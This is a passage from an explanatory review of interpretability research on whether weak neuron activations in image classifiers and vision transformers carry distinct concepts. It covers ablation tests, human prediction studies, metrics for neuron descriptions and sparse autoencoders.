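Training may partly explain the difference between models. Haider and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and GPT-2 (trained them further on labelled tasks) but used Llama as it was. Training a model to distinguish categories should push the activations for those categories apart, especially near the output. In GPT-2, the activations overlapped heavily in the early layers, and distinct bands began to appear around the fifth or sixth of its twelve layers.

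The greater overlap between bands in less important neurons is some evidence against weak activations encoding concepts cleanly. Haider and colleagues rank importance by the average size of a neuron's activation for a category, so the bands are hardest to tell apart in neurons that respond weakly to that category. This does not directly test the low-activation range, however, because these neurons can take negative values, and a band near zero may lie in the middle of a neuron's range instead of at the bottom.

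In *Polysemy of Synthetic Neurons*, Pichat, Pogrund and colleagues (2025) examined how similar a neuron's inputs are at different activation levels. They took the 100 tokens, or pieces of text, that most activated each neuron on average in an early layer of GPT2-XL. Among these tokens, they identified groups that the neuron shared with strongly connected neurons in the layer below. They used the model's embeddings to measure how close each token was to all the groups.

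In 78% of the 614 neurons tested, the ten most activating tokens were closer to the groups, on average, than the ten least activating of the 100. The effect was modest, since a token picked at random from the top ten would be closer than one picked at random from the bottom ten about 62% of the time. The difference was statistically significant in only 23% of the individual neurons. The researchers also report correlations of about 0.8 between activation and closeness, but they calculated these after averaging over hundreds of neurons, which hides most of the variation within each one.

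So the tokens become more uniform as activation rises. But all 100 tokens are among the neuron's strongest inputs, so the study doesn't cover the low-activation range. Pichat and colleagues also summarise their earlier work, which found that groups of similar tokens overlapped in activation instead of occupying separate segments. That finding is hard to reconcile with neat activation bands, at least in the early layers they studied.

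### What a later layer could do with separate bands

Suppose a neuron in a vision network had activations between 0.1 and 0.3 for closets and between 0.8 and 1 for amusement parks. A person who knew this could tell the two apart from the activation alone, provided few other pictures fell in the same ranges, but this wouldn't show that the network can do so.

In the layer that La Rosa and colleagues studied, the network mostly can't treat a neuron's weak activations as a different signal from its strong ones. ResNet18 averages each neuron's map over the picture and then computes every category's score as a weighted sum of these averages. If the neuron's weight for "amusement park" is 0.5, an average of 1 adds 0.5 to that score, and an average of 0.2 adds 0.1. A closet that activates the neuron weakly therefore raises the "amusement park" score slightly, and other neurons have to outweigh this.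 The averaging also removes much of the information about which band each activation was in. A picture with an activation of 0.2 at all 49 positions has about the same average as one with an activation of 1 at ten positions and 0 elsewhere.

The closet signal could still be useful when summed over many neurons, as in the earlier example with 25. But then it wouldn't matter whether closets had a separate band in any one neuron.

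An earlier layer has more options, because the network applies further ReLUs after it. For an activation a, the combination

ReLU(a − 0.1) − 2 ReLU(a − 0.2) + ReLU(a − 0.3)

is positive only between 0.1 and 0.3, so it detects closets and ignores amusement parks. But it takes three neurons to read one band. That is a poor bargain if the purpose of sharing was to save neurons, unless those three also do other work. An inhibiting neuron that is active for amusement parks would be cheaper, as in the asymmetric superposition that Elhage and colleagues found in a toy model.

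Separate bands could also arise by chance, so they don't show that training favoured the arrangement. The rotation test that Bau and colleagues used for the top 0.5% of activations could check whether the bands are at least specific to the neurons. They would be if a trained layer's neurons had more distinct bands than random mixtures of the same neurons. La Rosa and colleagues compared trained networks with untrained ones, but that can't answer this question, because random mixtures of a trained layer's neurons also reflect what the network has learned.

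### Older and newer vision networks

The image networks in the five-cluster study are old. AlexNet dates from 2012, and VGG-16, ResNet18 and DenseNet161 followed over the next five years. The general pattern of scores was similar in all four, and in a ResNet18 trained on objects instead of scenes. But La Rosa and colleagues report the share of default labels only for ResNet18 and DenseNet161. La Rosa's later thesis, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024), gives the same comparison for the same two networks.

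Many newer systems use vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and combine information across them. Researchers don't appear to have repeated the five-cluster analysis on these networks. *CLIP-Dissect* describes neurons in one vision transformer, but its comparison of wider ranges covers only the two ResNets. Recent studies still tend to start with the strongest activations. *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (2025) ranks 500 artificial pictures of shapes by how strongly they activate each neuron in CLIP's image network, then uses only the top few to look for selective neurons. *NeuronEye* (2026), which studies sparse units instead of ordinary neurons, illustrates each unit with the patches that activate it most.

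The ResNet18 results may not apply directly to vision transformers, which usually use GELU instead of ReLU. GELU lets small negative values through, so DenseNet161, which has default labels on both sides of zero, may be the better guide. But unlike values that a ReLU removes, a transformer neuron's slightly negative outputs reach the next layer, so any concept they carry could affect what the network does.

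## Ablation tests of how much weak activations affect the output

A label describes what tends to be in the picture when a neuron is weakly active, but the network may not use that information. Researchers test this by ablation: they replace activations with zero or another value and measure how the output changes. In tests on single neurons of ResNet-50, weakly activating pictures account for a fair share of each neuron's effect on the output. But setting the weakest activations to zero in all neurons of the last hidden layer at once barely reduces the network's accuracy.

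### Switching off one neuron at a time

Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, asked whether a neuron affects the output mainly on the pictures that activate it most. They used a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They set one channel at a time to zero and recorded the change in accuracy and loss on each of the 50,000 validation pictures. A neuron's impact on picture n is

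Iₙ = ½[(cₙ − c′ₙ)/C + (ℓ′ₙ − ℓₙ)/L],

where cₙ is 1 if the intact network classifies the picture correctly and 0 otherwise, ℓₙ is its loss on the picture, and c′ₙ and ℓ′ₙ are the same quantities without the neuron. C and L are the intact network's total number of correct answers and total loss. A positive impact means that the neuron helps.

They then ranked the pictures by the neuron's activation, averaged over the picture, and defined the Top Impact of a fraction β of the pictures as

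TI(β) = (sum of |Iₙ| over the top β)/(sum of |Iₙ| over all pictures).

If every picture had the same impact, TI(β) would equal β. The table gives the average TI(β) for neurons at depths from the first convolution to the last stage, layer4.

| Pictures included | First convolution | layer2 | layer3 | layer4 | All neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.6% | 1.4% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Top 2% | 2.7% | 4.2% | 8.7% | 13.6% | 10.2% |
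| Top 10% | 12.4% | 16.5% | 28.3% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| Top 50% | 55.2% | 62.1% | 76.9% | 84.6% | 77.5% |

On average, the bottom half of the pictures therefore accounts for about 23% of a neuron's impact. Oikarinen and Weng conclude that the impact is spread quite evenly over all inputs. That is a good description of the first convolution, where the bottom half accounts for 45%. It fits layer4 less well, because the bottom half accounts for only 15% there and a picture in the top 0.2% has about 32 times the impact of an average picture in the bottom half.

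Still, the result is a fair criticism of labelling methods that use only the strongest activations. The 100 pictures in the top 0.2%, as many as *CLIP-Dissect* uses with its preferred scoring rule, account for 1.5% of the impact. Much of the rest comes from quite weak activations. In layer4, pictures outside the top 10% account for about 61% of the impact. For one layer4 neuron that Oikarinen and Weng illustrate, those pictures all have average activations below 1.13, which is less than 15% of the neuron's maximum of 7.84.

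### Describing a neuron's whole range

Oikarinen and Weng also propose a way to describe a neuron at every level of activation. Their linear explanations predict the activation as a weighted sum of concepts. One layer4 neuron's explanation is

2.45 × (decapod crustacean) + 1.30 × (wind instrument) + 0.47,

where each concept is 1 if the picture shows it and 0 if not. The predicted activation is 2.92 for a lobster, 1.77 for a flute and 0.47 for a picture with neither.

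To find the concepts, they use either ImageNet's labels or estimates from SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP. A regression that favours few concepts picks out candidates. A search then adds one concept at a time, up to ten, as long as each raises the correlation with the real activations by more than 0.02. The explanations of layer4 neurons contain between four and five concepts on average.

Neuron 136 in layer4 is their clearest example of a second concept in the weaker range. They divided its activations into eight equal steps between zero and the maximum, and charted which categories appeared at each step. Its strongest activations came from snow and skiing, including snowmobiles and sleds, and its weaker ones from dog-like animals. Methods that looked only at the top activations missed the dogs. Neuron 140 responds to birds throughout, but to different types at different levels.

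Neuron 136 seems to show the pattern in question, but dogs and snow are not as unrelated as cats and cars. ImageNet has categories for dogsleds and Siberian huskies, so the neuron might respond weakly to dogs because they often appear in the snow. One could check whether it responds more to huskies than to other breeds. About 120 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories are dog breeds, so dogs would make up roughly 12% of the pictures at any activation level by chance. Oikarinen and Weng present the neuron as an example and don't count how many others show the same pattern.

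The explanations were tested on all the neurons in layer4. A different SigLIP model used only the explanation to predict each neuron's activation on 10,000 new pictures. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.38 with the real activations, compared with 0.19 for descriptions from *CLIP-Dissect* and 0.12 for labels from Network Dissection. Some of the advantage came from using related models to write and test the explanations. When an original CLIP model made the predictions, the correlation fell to 0.30.

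A second score measures how much the loss changes, in either direction, when the neuron's activation is replaced with the predicted one. It is 1 if the loss stays the same on every picture, and 0 if the prediction does no better than the neuron's mean activation. Linear explanations averaged 0.07, and the older methods 0.02 or less.

A score of 0.07 is consistent with a correlation of 0.38. The best linear prediction with a correlation of ρ has a typical error of √(1 − ρ²) times the activation's standard deviation, or about 0.93 standard deviations for ρ = 0.38. If the change in loss is proportional to the error, the prediction removes only 7% of the change that replacing the activation with its mean would cause. So even good explanations leave most of a neuron's behaviour unexplained, and most of that behaviour consists of weak activations. Better explanations or a better simulator might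 account for some of the rest, but Oikarinen and Weng think much of the difficulty is that the neurons have no simple explanation.

### Why an effect on the output doesn't prove a concept

Top Impact adds up absolute changes, so it includes harmful effects as well as helpful ones. If a neuron's weak activations lowered the loss by 0.01 on half of the pictures that activate it weakly and raised it by 0.01 on the other half, removing them would leave the average loss unchanged, but every change would count towards the neuron's impact. The 23% for the bottom half therefore shows that these activations affect the output, but noise would affect it too. Adding up the signed impacts for each range would show whether the weak activations help on balance.

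Zero is also an unusual value for some neurons. The published explanations of several layer4 neurons include a constant between 0.40 and 0.55, the predicted activation for a picture with none of the listed concepts. Setting such a neuron to zero removes this constant as well as any information about the picture.

The neuron for crustaceans and wind instruments shows how much this could matter. Suppose that each concept appears in 1% of pictures, that the activations exactly match the explanation, and that the impact is proportional to the activation removed. The pictures with neither concept would then account for

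(0.98 × 0.47)/(0.98 × 0.47 + 0.01 × 2.92 + 0.01 × 1.77) ≈ 91%

of the neuron's total impact, although the neuron has the same activation on all of them and can't tell them apart. This example exaggerates the problem. It would give the bottom half of the pictures 46% of the impact, compared with the real average of 15% in layer4. But some of that 15% may well have the same cause.

Averaging over each picture also matters, because a low average can come from a few strong activations. If a small dog activates a layer4 neuron at 5 in two of its 49 positions and the rest are 0, the average is only 0.2. The network averages layer4 activations this way before computing the category scores, so the average is the right quantity for predicting the effect on the output, but it is a poor guide to what the neuron detects at each position. Earlier layers pass on the activation at each position separately,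 so later neurons may still use strong activations in a picture with a low average.

### Choosing the replacement value

*Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) points out that setting a neuron to any constant has the same effect as deleting it and adjusting the biases of the next layer. The choice of constant therefore determines how much the next layer's input shifts on a typical picture. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), a study of language models, calls zero arbitrary for this reason and lists alternatives, including the neuron's mean activation and its activation on another input (resample ablation). *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) uses the constant that gives the lowest loss.

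In the crustacean example, the mean activation is about 0.51. Replacing every activation with the mean would shift each picture with neither concept by only 0.04, but there are so many of these pictures that they would account for half of the total change. Using a constant of 0.47 instead would leave their activations unchanged.

*On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that setting neurons to their mean damaged performance more than setting them to zero. This may be because a neuron can be at zero for most pictures. If it is 0 on 90% of them and 1 on the rest, setting it to its mean of 0.1 adds a small false signal to the 90%. According to *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation*, the relative damage of the two methods depends on the activation function, the regularisation used in training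 and the order of ablation.

### Masking one range of activations

La Rosa and colleagues ran a more direct test on the five activation ranges they had labelled in ResNet18. They masked the activations in one range at a time and counted how many of the network's predictions changed.

| Masked activations | Predictions changed |
|---|---|
| Cluster 1 (lowest) | 9.7% |
| Cluster 2 | 12.9% |
| Cluster 3 | 12.3% |
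| Cluster 4 | 11.6% |
| Cluster 5 (highest) | 13.8% |
| Top 0.5% only | 12.9% |

They argue that if the network didn't use a range of activations, masking it would never change a prediction, and conclude that the full spectrum affects the decision. That is correct, but a range can affect predictions even if it carries only noise. If the network gives "bedroom" a score of 5.00 and "hotel room" a score of 4.99, removing a random contribution of 0.02 from "bedroom" changes the answer. The percentages also don't show whether the changes made the predictions worse. One would need to measure the change in accuracy or loss and compare it with the effect of random disturbances of the same size.

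By the earlier estimate, the lowest cluster covers about a third of all positions, nearly 70 times as many as the top 0.5%, yet masking it changed fewer predictions. An individual weak activation therefore has far less effect than an individual strong one.

La Rosa and colleagues do not specify whether they masked one neuron or the whole layer, but the whole layer seems more likely. Each picture has 49 positions, so the top 0.5% of one neuron's activations can appear in at most about a quarter of the pictures. It would be surprising if removing these activations changed the prediction for half of those pictures.

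In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, masking only one concept's range also preserved the language models' general knowledge and reasoning better than masking the whole neuron. But masking a range changes fewer activations, so it should do less damage even if the range had nothing to do with the concept. Comparing it with masking the same number of randomly chosen activations is more informative.

### Removing the weakest activations from a whole layer

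The best evidence on whether an image classifier needs its weak activations comes from *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Djurisic, Bozanic and colleagues, 2022), which presents a method for detecting pictures that don't belong to any of a network's training categories. The method removes the weakest activations from a trained network without any further training.

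One ablation test used the 2,048 averaged activations from which ResNet-50 computes its category scores. For each picture, researchers set the lowest activations to zero and left the others unchanged. Accuracy on ImageNet was 76.13% with all the activations and 76.01% without the lowest 65%, a net loss of about 60 correct answers in 50,000. Accuracy was 74.98% without the lowest 90%, and about 65% when only the top 1%, or about 20 neurons, remained.

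Unlike single-neuron ablation, this test can remove nearly all of a concept that is spread thinly over many neurons. The tiny loss of accuracy at 65% suggests that the last layer hardly needs such concepts to classify correctly. It also suggests that many of the single-neuron effects in Top Impact cancel out or come from a roughly constant level of activity.

The method sets one cutoff per picture for all neurons, so the activations it removes are not exactly those in each neuron's low range. If one neuron never exceeds 0.5 and another often reaches 5, the method may remove the first neuron's strongest activation and keep a weak one from the second. Accuracy is also a coarse measure, because the loss can rise while the top category stays the same. Using a separate cutoff for each neuron and reporting the loss as well as accuracy would measure the effect of weak activations more directly.

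Djurisic and colleagues also changed the activations they kept. When they removed the lowest 65% and set the rest to the same positive value, accuracy was still 74.12%. Even random values between 0 and 10 gave 72.16%. In this layer, knowing which neurons are among the most active is nearly enough to classify the picture. This makes it unlikely that medium and strong activations of the same neuron mean different things, at least for choosing the category.

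Removing weak activations served its original purpose, which was to help the network reject unfamiliar pictures. With the cutoff set to accept 95% of familiar pictures, the network wrongly accepted 58% of unfamiliar ones. Removing the lowest 60% of activations reduced this to 50%, and removing 90% and scaling up the rest reduced it to 23%. Some of the weak activity seems to interfere with this task, at least.

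Earlier layers depend more on the activations that this method removes. When Djurisic and colleagues removed the lowest 90% of values at the end of the first of ResNet-50's four blocks, accuracy was 29%. It was 63% when they did this at the end of the second block and 75% at the end of the third. They removed the values just before the ReLU, which would have set the negative ones to zero anyway. If half of the values were negative, removing the lowest 90% would eliminate four fifths of the positive ones.

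This matches the pattern in Top Impact, where weakly activating pictures matter most in the early layers. But it doesn't show that weak activations in those layers encode second concepts. They may be graded responses to faint edges or imperfect curves, which the network could still depend on.

### Shuffling weak activations between pictures

A stronger test would shuffle a single neuron's weak activations, those between zero and a chosen cutoff, among the pictures and positions where they occurred. The strong activations and the zeros would stay where they were. The neuron would keep the same mean and distribution of values, so a rise in loss would have to come from breaking the link between the weak activations and the rest of the network's response to the picture, rather than from an unusual replacement value.

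If the weak range held only independent noise, shuffling would leave the average loss roughly unchanged. If the loss rose, researchers could check which pictures caused the rise. For neuron 136, those pictures might show faint or distant snow, which would support the graded answer. If they showed dogs without any snow, the network would probably be using the neuron's weak activations for dogs.

Researchers would need to repeat the test on many neurons at once, in case a concept is spread across them, and on random directions in the same layer as a control. Even then, a rise in loss would not prove that the weak activations carry a concept. One neuron's weak activations might only cancel interference in another, and shuffling them would still raise the loss by breaking that cancellation.

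No published test appears to shuffle only the weak activations of an image classifier. *Unit Impulse Response as an Explainer of Redundancy* (2019) comes closest. It shuffles all of a channel's activations between images, then measures how much the next layer's output and the network's accuracy change. This shows how much the network depends on the channel as a whole. Shuffling only the activations below a cutoff would be a small change to the experiment.

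### Vision transformers

In a vision transformer, layers of neurons alternate with attention layers, which move information between patches of the image. In *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) studied each neuron's "second-order effect", which is its effect on the output through later attention layers.

They replaced these effects with their averages for all the neurons in a layer at once, then measured how accurately CLIP classified ImageNet pictures. When they kept each neuron's effects unchanged only on the pictures where those effects were largest, accuracy barely changed. When they replaced each neuron's effects only on the 100 pictures where they were largest, accuracy fell substantially. They conclude that each neuron has a significant effect on fewer than 2% of pictures.

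That result differs greatly from the even spread that Oikarinen and Weng describe, but the experiments also differ in important ways. Gandelsman and colleagues ablated to the mean instead of zero, so a constant level of activity could not count as an effect. They also measured how well the whole layer worked without the small effects, which lets harmful and helpful changes cancel out.

This result is evidence against a large role for weak effects. A weak effect isn't quite the same as a weak activation, though, because the size of the effect also depends on the output's attention to that part of the picture. The experiment also leaves the direct path from these neurons to later neurons intact, so weak activations could still affect later neurons.

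The extra concepts that Gandelsman and colleagues found were in the strong range. The pictures on which a neuron had its largest effects often showed unrelated things, such as cars and boats. Neurons shared between concepts also caused mistakes. When Gandelsman and colleagues generated dog pictures containing objects that share neurons with "deer", CLIP chose "deer" over "dog" for about 23 in 100 of them. When they chose the neurons at random, it did so for fewer than one in 100. So an extra concept can affect the output without being useful to the network.

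They also found that ablation can understate a neuron's role. Accuracy was 52.3% when they replaced the activations of all the neurons in layer 9 with their means, but 29.6% when they replaced only the neurons' second-order effects. This seems to happen because later layers partly compensate when the activations themselves change, which researchers call self-repair. A small effect in an early or middle layer is therefore weak evidence that the network doesn't use an activation. Self-repair can't explain why ResNet-50 performed so well without the weak activations in its last hidden layer, because no hidden layers come after it.

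Oikarinen and Weng applied their linear explanations to two vision transformers but measured Top Impact only in ResNet-50. For neurons in the last block, the average correlation was 0.35 in the smaller model and 0.22 in the larger one. The explanations averaged fewer than two concepts because the neurons tended to be either easy to describe or almost impossible to describe. Between 5% and 7% of the neurons were almost completely inactive on every picture.

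More recent work suggests that vision transformers can work with far fewer active neurons. *Towards the Connection between Activation Sparsity and Flat Minima* (2026) trained several of them with a modified activation function that makes many more activations exactly zero, and accuracy fell only slightly. This doesn't isolate the effect of weak activations, since the networks could also have learned to use their strong ones differently.

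## Tests of whether people and descriptions can predict weak activations

If a neuron's weak activations carry a concept that people can name, someone who knows the name should be able to predict those activations on new pictures. Researchers have tested this by showing people example pictures and asking which new picture activates the neuron more, or by comparing a written description with the neuron's activations. If "snow" predicted both the strong and the weak activations of a neuron, that would support the graded answer rather than a second concept.

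### Choosing between two pictures

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, showed crowd workers nine pictures that strongly activate a neuron and nine that activate it least. The workers then chose which of two new pictures they thought activated the neuron more. The study covered 767 neurons from nine networks, including InceptionV1, ResNet-50, ConvNeXt and two vision transformers. When the new pictures came from the extreme ends of a neuron's activations, the workers chose correctly about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than InceptionV1.

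Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the task for two of the networks, both versions of ResNet-50, with less extreme new pictures. They took the strongly activating picture from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile and also chose a less extreme weakly activating one, but kept the same example pictures. Accuracy fell sharply at the 99th percentile and fell further at the lower percentiles. The neurons that people understood best with the most extreme pictures were not reliably the ones they understood best in the harder task.

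So the pictures that activate a neuron most strongly are a poor guide to its weaker activations, but this doesn't show that the weaker activations are noise. Flamingos make up only 0.1% of ImageNet, so accuracy would fall at the 99th percentile even for a neuron that detected them perfectly. And if a cat neuron also responded weakly to cars, the example pictures would show only cats, so people couldn't learn from them that the neuron responds to cars.

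Zimmermann and colleagues considered a version of this objection. They found that the distribution of activations has a single peak and tapers off smoothly, and argued that pictures at the 95th percentile should therefore reflect the same behaviour as those with the strongest activations. But two groups of pictures can together produce a single peak, as they do in the earlier example with snow, where the groups' averages differ by two standard deviations. The distributions they show also come from 15 neurons in InceptionV1, a network that was not part of the harder task.

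People may also score above 50% on this task by chance. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) replaced the strongly activating examples with pictures from the middle of each neuron's ranking, which should reveal almost nothing about the neuron. People still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, probably by rejecting the picture that resembled the least activating examples. An accuracy of 55% on weaker activations would therefore be little evidence that people understood them.

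### Which scores notice a bad description

Many common scores for written descriptions barely change when the description gets much worse. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested 18 scores by changing the labels that show which pictures contain a neuron's best-matching concept. In one test, they removed a random half of the labels to imitate a description that is too narrow. In the other, they doubled the number of labels by adding new ones to random pictures, to imitate a description that is too broad. For seven of the scores, the table shows the share of neurons whose score fell by more than 0.001.

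| Score | What it measures | Labels removed | Labels added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Share of strongly activating pictures that show the concept | 99% | 0% |
| Precision | Share of the concept's pictures that activate the neuron strongly | 46% | 100% |
| AUC | How well the labels rank strongly activating pictures above others | 95% | 59% |
| Mean difference | Average activation with the concept, minus the average without it | 60% | 99% |
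| Correlation, half of the pictures from the top | Match between labels and activations | 88% | 60% |
| Correlation, all pictures | The same, over the whole range | 99% | 100% |
| IoU | Overlap of labels and strong activations | 94% | 100% |

Only five scores passed both tests: IoU, correlation over all pictures, cosine similarity and two others that combine precision and recall. When researchers ask people whether a description fits a neuron's top pictures, they measure recall, which never fell when labels were added. Precision and the mean difference often did not fall when labels were removed. A description that names only one of a neuron's two concepts is missing labels in the same way, so these scores are poor at revealing polysemanticity.

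Most failures occur with rare concepts. Suppose 50 of 50,000 pictures strongly activate a neuron, and only those 50 show its concept. If we also label 50 other pictures with the concept, half of the labels are wrong, and the IoU falls from 1 to 0.5. But the false labels affect only one in 1,000 of the other pictures, so the AUC falls only from 1 to 0.9995. Oikarinen and colleagues classify the two-picture task as roughly an AUC.

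Even correlation can miss a concept in the weak range, because this test removes labels at random rather than specifically from weakly activating pictures. For example, a neuron might output 1 for cats, 0.2 for cars and 0 for everything else, with cats and cars each in a separate 1% of pictures. The description "cat" has a correlation of 0.98 with this neuron. "Cat or car" is more complete but reaches only 0.83, because it treats the two concepts as equally strong. Giving each concept its own weight, as linear explanations do, could fix this. Calculating the correlation only over pictures with activations below 0.5 would test the weak range more directly, and "car" would then score 1.

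### Sampling the whole range

Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Top Activations*, used correlation over the whole range in a crowdsourced study. Paying people to label all 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures for one description would cost about $600. A small random sample would be cheaper but might contain no examples of a rare concept. They therefore sampled some pictures more often than others, with probability

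q(x) = 0.8 s(x) + 0.2 p(x),

where p(x) is the same for every picture, and s(x) is higher for pictures likely to contribute more to the correlation. These are pictures on which the activation and the concept label are both far from their averages. The true labels are unknown at this stage, so SigLIP estimates them.

Each picture gets a weight of p(x)/q(x) to correct for the uneven sampling, so a picture that is ten times as likely to be sampled counts a tenth as much. Most weakly activating pictures are sampled less often and count for more, though the 0.2 in the formula limits the weight to 5. This method reaches the same accuracy as uniform sampling with about one-thirteenth as many pictures.

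The raters also give the wrong answer about 23% of the time. If 10 of 1,000 pictures show a concept, a typical rater would find about eight of them but wrongly select about 228 others. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore use Bayes' rule to combine several ratings with a prior probability that the concept is present. With a prior of 5%, two "yes" answers out of three raise the probability to only 15%, although a majority vote would count the concept as present. Three "yes" answers raise it to 66%. The prior can also come from SigLIP's estimate for each picture. This reduces the number of ratings needed to about a third, and the two techniques together cut the cost of the study from about $90,000 to $2,160.

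The study compared five description methods on 100 neurons from a late layer of ResNet-50 and 100 from a vision transformer. For each description, three raters labelled 180 pictures. The best method was linear explanations limited to one concept, with an average correlation of only about 0.2. Even this may be too high, because SigLIP was used both to help write those descriptions and to supply the prior. With the constant 5% prior, the method still ranked first, but its average fell from 0.18 to 0.13 for ResNet-50 and from 0.25 to 0.10 for the transformer. Some descriptions scored much higher than average, including one with a correlation above 0.5 for a transformer neuron that seemed to respond only to ibexes and mountain goats.

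A concept can be real even when the correlation is only 0.2, which leaves 96% of the variance unexplained. In the snow example, the correlation between "snow" and the neuron's activation is also about 0.2, although snow pictures usually have higher activations than background ones. The correlation is low because snow is rare, so most of the total variance comes from random variation among background pictures.

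### Why descriptions from top pictures are too narrow

Two of the five methods use language models to write descriptions, mainly from strongly activating pictures. They did no better than simpler methods. Oikarinen and colleagues think this is partly because the descriptions were too specific and varied more in quality between neurons.

Suppose that a neuron outputs 1 for huskies, 0.5 for other dogs and 0 for everything else, and that 50,000 pictures include 50 huskies and 450 other dogs. The 50 pictures that activate the neuron most all show huskies, so "husky" and "dog" both fit every one of them, and a method that uses only those pictures can't show which description is better. Over all the pictures, "dog" has a correlation of 0.96 with the neuron, compared with 0.55 for "husky".

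The language models in this comparison date from 2024. Current ones might describe pictures more accurately, but a better model would have the same problem if it were given only pictures of huskies.

### Neurons compared with learned directions

People might also fail to predict a neuron's activations because the network represents the concept across several neurons. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, compared single neurons with directions that combine many neurons. They studied 80 neurons from each of two image classifiers, ResNet-50 and VGG16, and took the 300 pictures that activated each neuron most. For each neuron, they approximated the whole layer's activations on these pictures as sums of ten patterns, and chose the pattern that was most often the strongest.

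In the two-picture task, people were correct 78.8% of the time for ResNet-50's neurons and 83.5% for the learned directions. But they could sometimes answer by noticing that a picture didn't show a particular object, such as a monkey. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with weakly activating examples from the same categories as the strongly activating ones, or from related categories. People were then correct 76.2% of the time for neurons and 85.1% for the learned directions, a wider gap than before. For VGG16, the figures were 77.1% and 81.5%. The learned directions were easier to understand in deeper layers, but neurons showed no clear trend.

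These results suggest that single neurons are part of the problem, although the experiments had no control with random directions. The experiments also didn't test the weak range, because each neuron's strongly activating examples came from its top 150 pictures out of 50,000. The problem could be worse for weak activations. If a concept is spread thinly over 25 neurons, as in the earlier example, people would often fail to predict one neuron's activation even though the layer represents the concept clearly.

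### What failed prediction can mean

When a prediction fails, the simplest explanation is that the weak activations are mostly noise or interference. But they might also follow a feature that people have no name for, such as a coarse pattern beside a fine one, which some neurons respond to. A written description would then fail to predict the activations, but people might still learn the feature from examples.

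In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin and colleagues asked people to click on the part of a new picture where they thought a feature would be active, a task that doesn't require naming the feature. The features came from sparse autoencoders trained on six vision transformers. Median scores ranged from 71 to 86, where 50 is chance. The network whose features people described most confidently had the lowest clicking score, so confidence was a poor guide to understanding. The examples again showed strong activations, but researchers could run the same task with examples from the weak range.

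A neuron might also mix too many concepts for a short description to capture. Suppose that its activation is the sum of 25 independent concepts, all equally common and equally strong. Each concept's correlation with the neuron is then 1/√25 = 0.2. The best one-concept description of this neuron therefore scores about the same as "snow" does for a neuron whose remaining variation is entirely noise, even though this neuron's activation contains no noise.

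Adding concepts would help distinguish these cases. Ten of the 25 concepts would reach a correlation of √(10/25) ≈ 0.63, while adding concepts to "snow" would not raise its correlation. In automated tests on ResNet-50's layer4, linear explanations improved from 0.24 with one concept to 0.38 with four or five. So these neurons seem to respond to more than one nameable concept, though the concepts may be related. The unexplained part could be noise or dozens of minor concepts.

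Finally, the method may be at fault, because the example pictures come from the wrong range, the description is poor, or the raters do not recognise the concept. In a small validation test for *Beyond Top Activations*, agreement was about 0.40 among crowd workers and 0.77 among three of the researchers, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some of the crowd workers' disagreement therefore came from the raters rather than the neurons.

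All of these causes lower the same accuracy or correlation, so researchers can't tell from a low score which one is responsible. To find out, they would have to change one thing at a time. They could take both the examples and the new pictures from the same weak range, and compare the results with those for random directions in the layer. If people still failed, the shuffling test described earlier could help distinguish noise from an unnamed feature or a complex mixture.

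## Separating shared neurons into features

A neuron's weak activations may make sense only when read together with those of other neurons. Researchers have tried to separate the concepts that share a neuron either by looking for directions that combine many neurons or by sorting the pictures that activate the neuron according to which of its inputs activated it. Both approaches find concepts that are hard to see in single neurons, but they reveal less about weak activations, because most of these methods discard weak values or start from the pictures that activate the neuron most strongly.

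### How a sparse autoencoder is trained

A sparse autoencoder takes a layer's activations x at one position of a picture and computes a value for each of its units:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ·(x − b) + cᵢ).

It then rebuilds the activations as a sum of the units' directions dᵢ:

x′ = b + Σ fᵢdᵢ.

Gradient descent adjusts all these weights and biases to lower the squared error plus the penalty, ‖x − x′‖² + λΣfᵢ, over a large sample of activations. There are usually more units than neurons, and researchers hope each unit will represent one feature of the original network.

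For a single neuron k, the sum becomes

x′ₖ = bₖ + Σ fᵢdᵢₖ,

which could explain a weak activation. Suppose a cat neuron has an activation of 0.3. If 0.1 is the constant bₖ and the other 0.2 comes from a car feature with a value of 2 and a weight of 0.1 on this neuron, the weak activation makes sense, although nobody could have worked that out from the neuron alone.

But training tends to remove weak values, because the penalty sets any feature weaker than λ/2 to zero. This cutoff applies to the total strength of the pattern, not to each neuron's share of it. In the earlier example with 25 neurons, a feature that adds 0.2 to each has a total length of 1, and a penalty of λ = 0.1 only reduces it to 0.95. The same penalty would remove a feature that adds 0.04 to a single neuron.

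Other autoencoders replace the penalty with a fixed number of active units. Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, keeps the 32 largest values at each position and sets the rest to zero, so a feature would be lost wherever 32 others were stronger. With 16 units per neuron, a layer of 500 neurons would have 8,000 units, of which at most 32 could be active at each position.

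The squared error also gives weak activations little weight. If a neuron's activation is 1 at 2% of positions, 0.1 at 20% and 0 elsewhere, the weak activations are ten times as common but contribute only 9% of the sum of squares. An autoencoder could reconstruct none of them and still account for the other 91%.

The choice of training data adds to the problem. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, sampled positions in proportion to how active the layer was, and Bozoukov used only the ten most active positions in each picture. Both wanted to save computing time, since most positions show background. A neuron can still be weakly active at the sampled positions, but the autoencoders had few examples of faint patterns to learn from.

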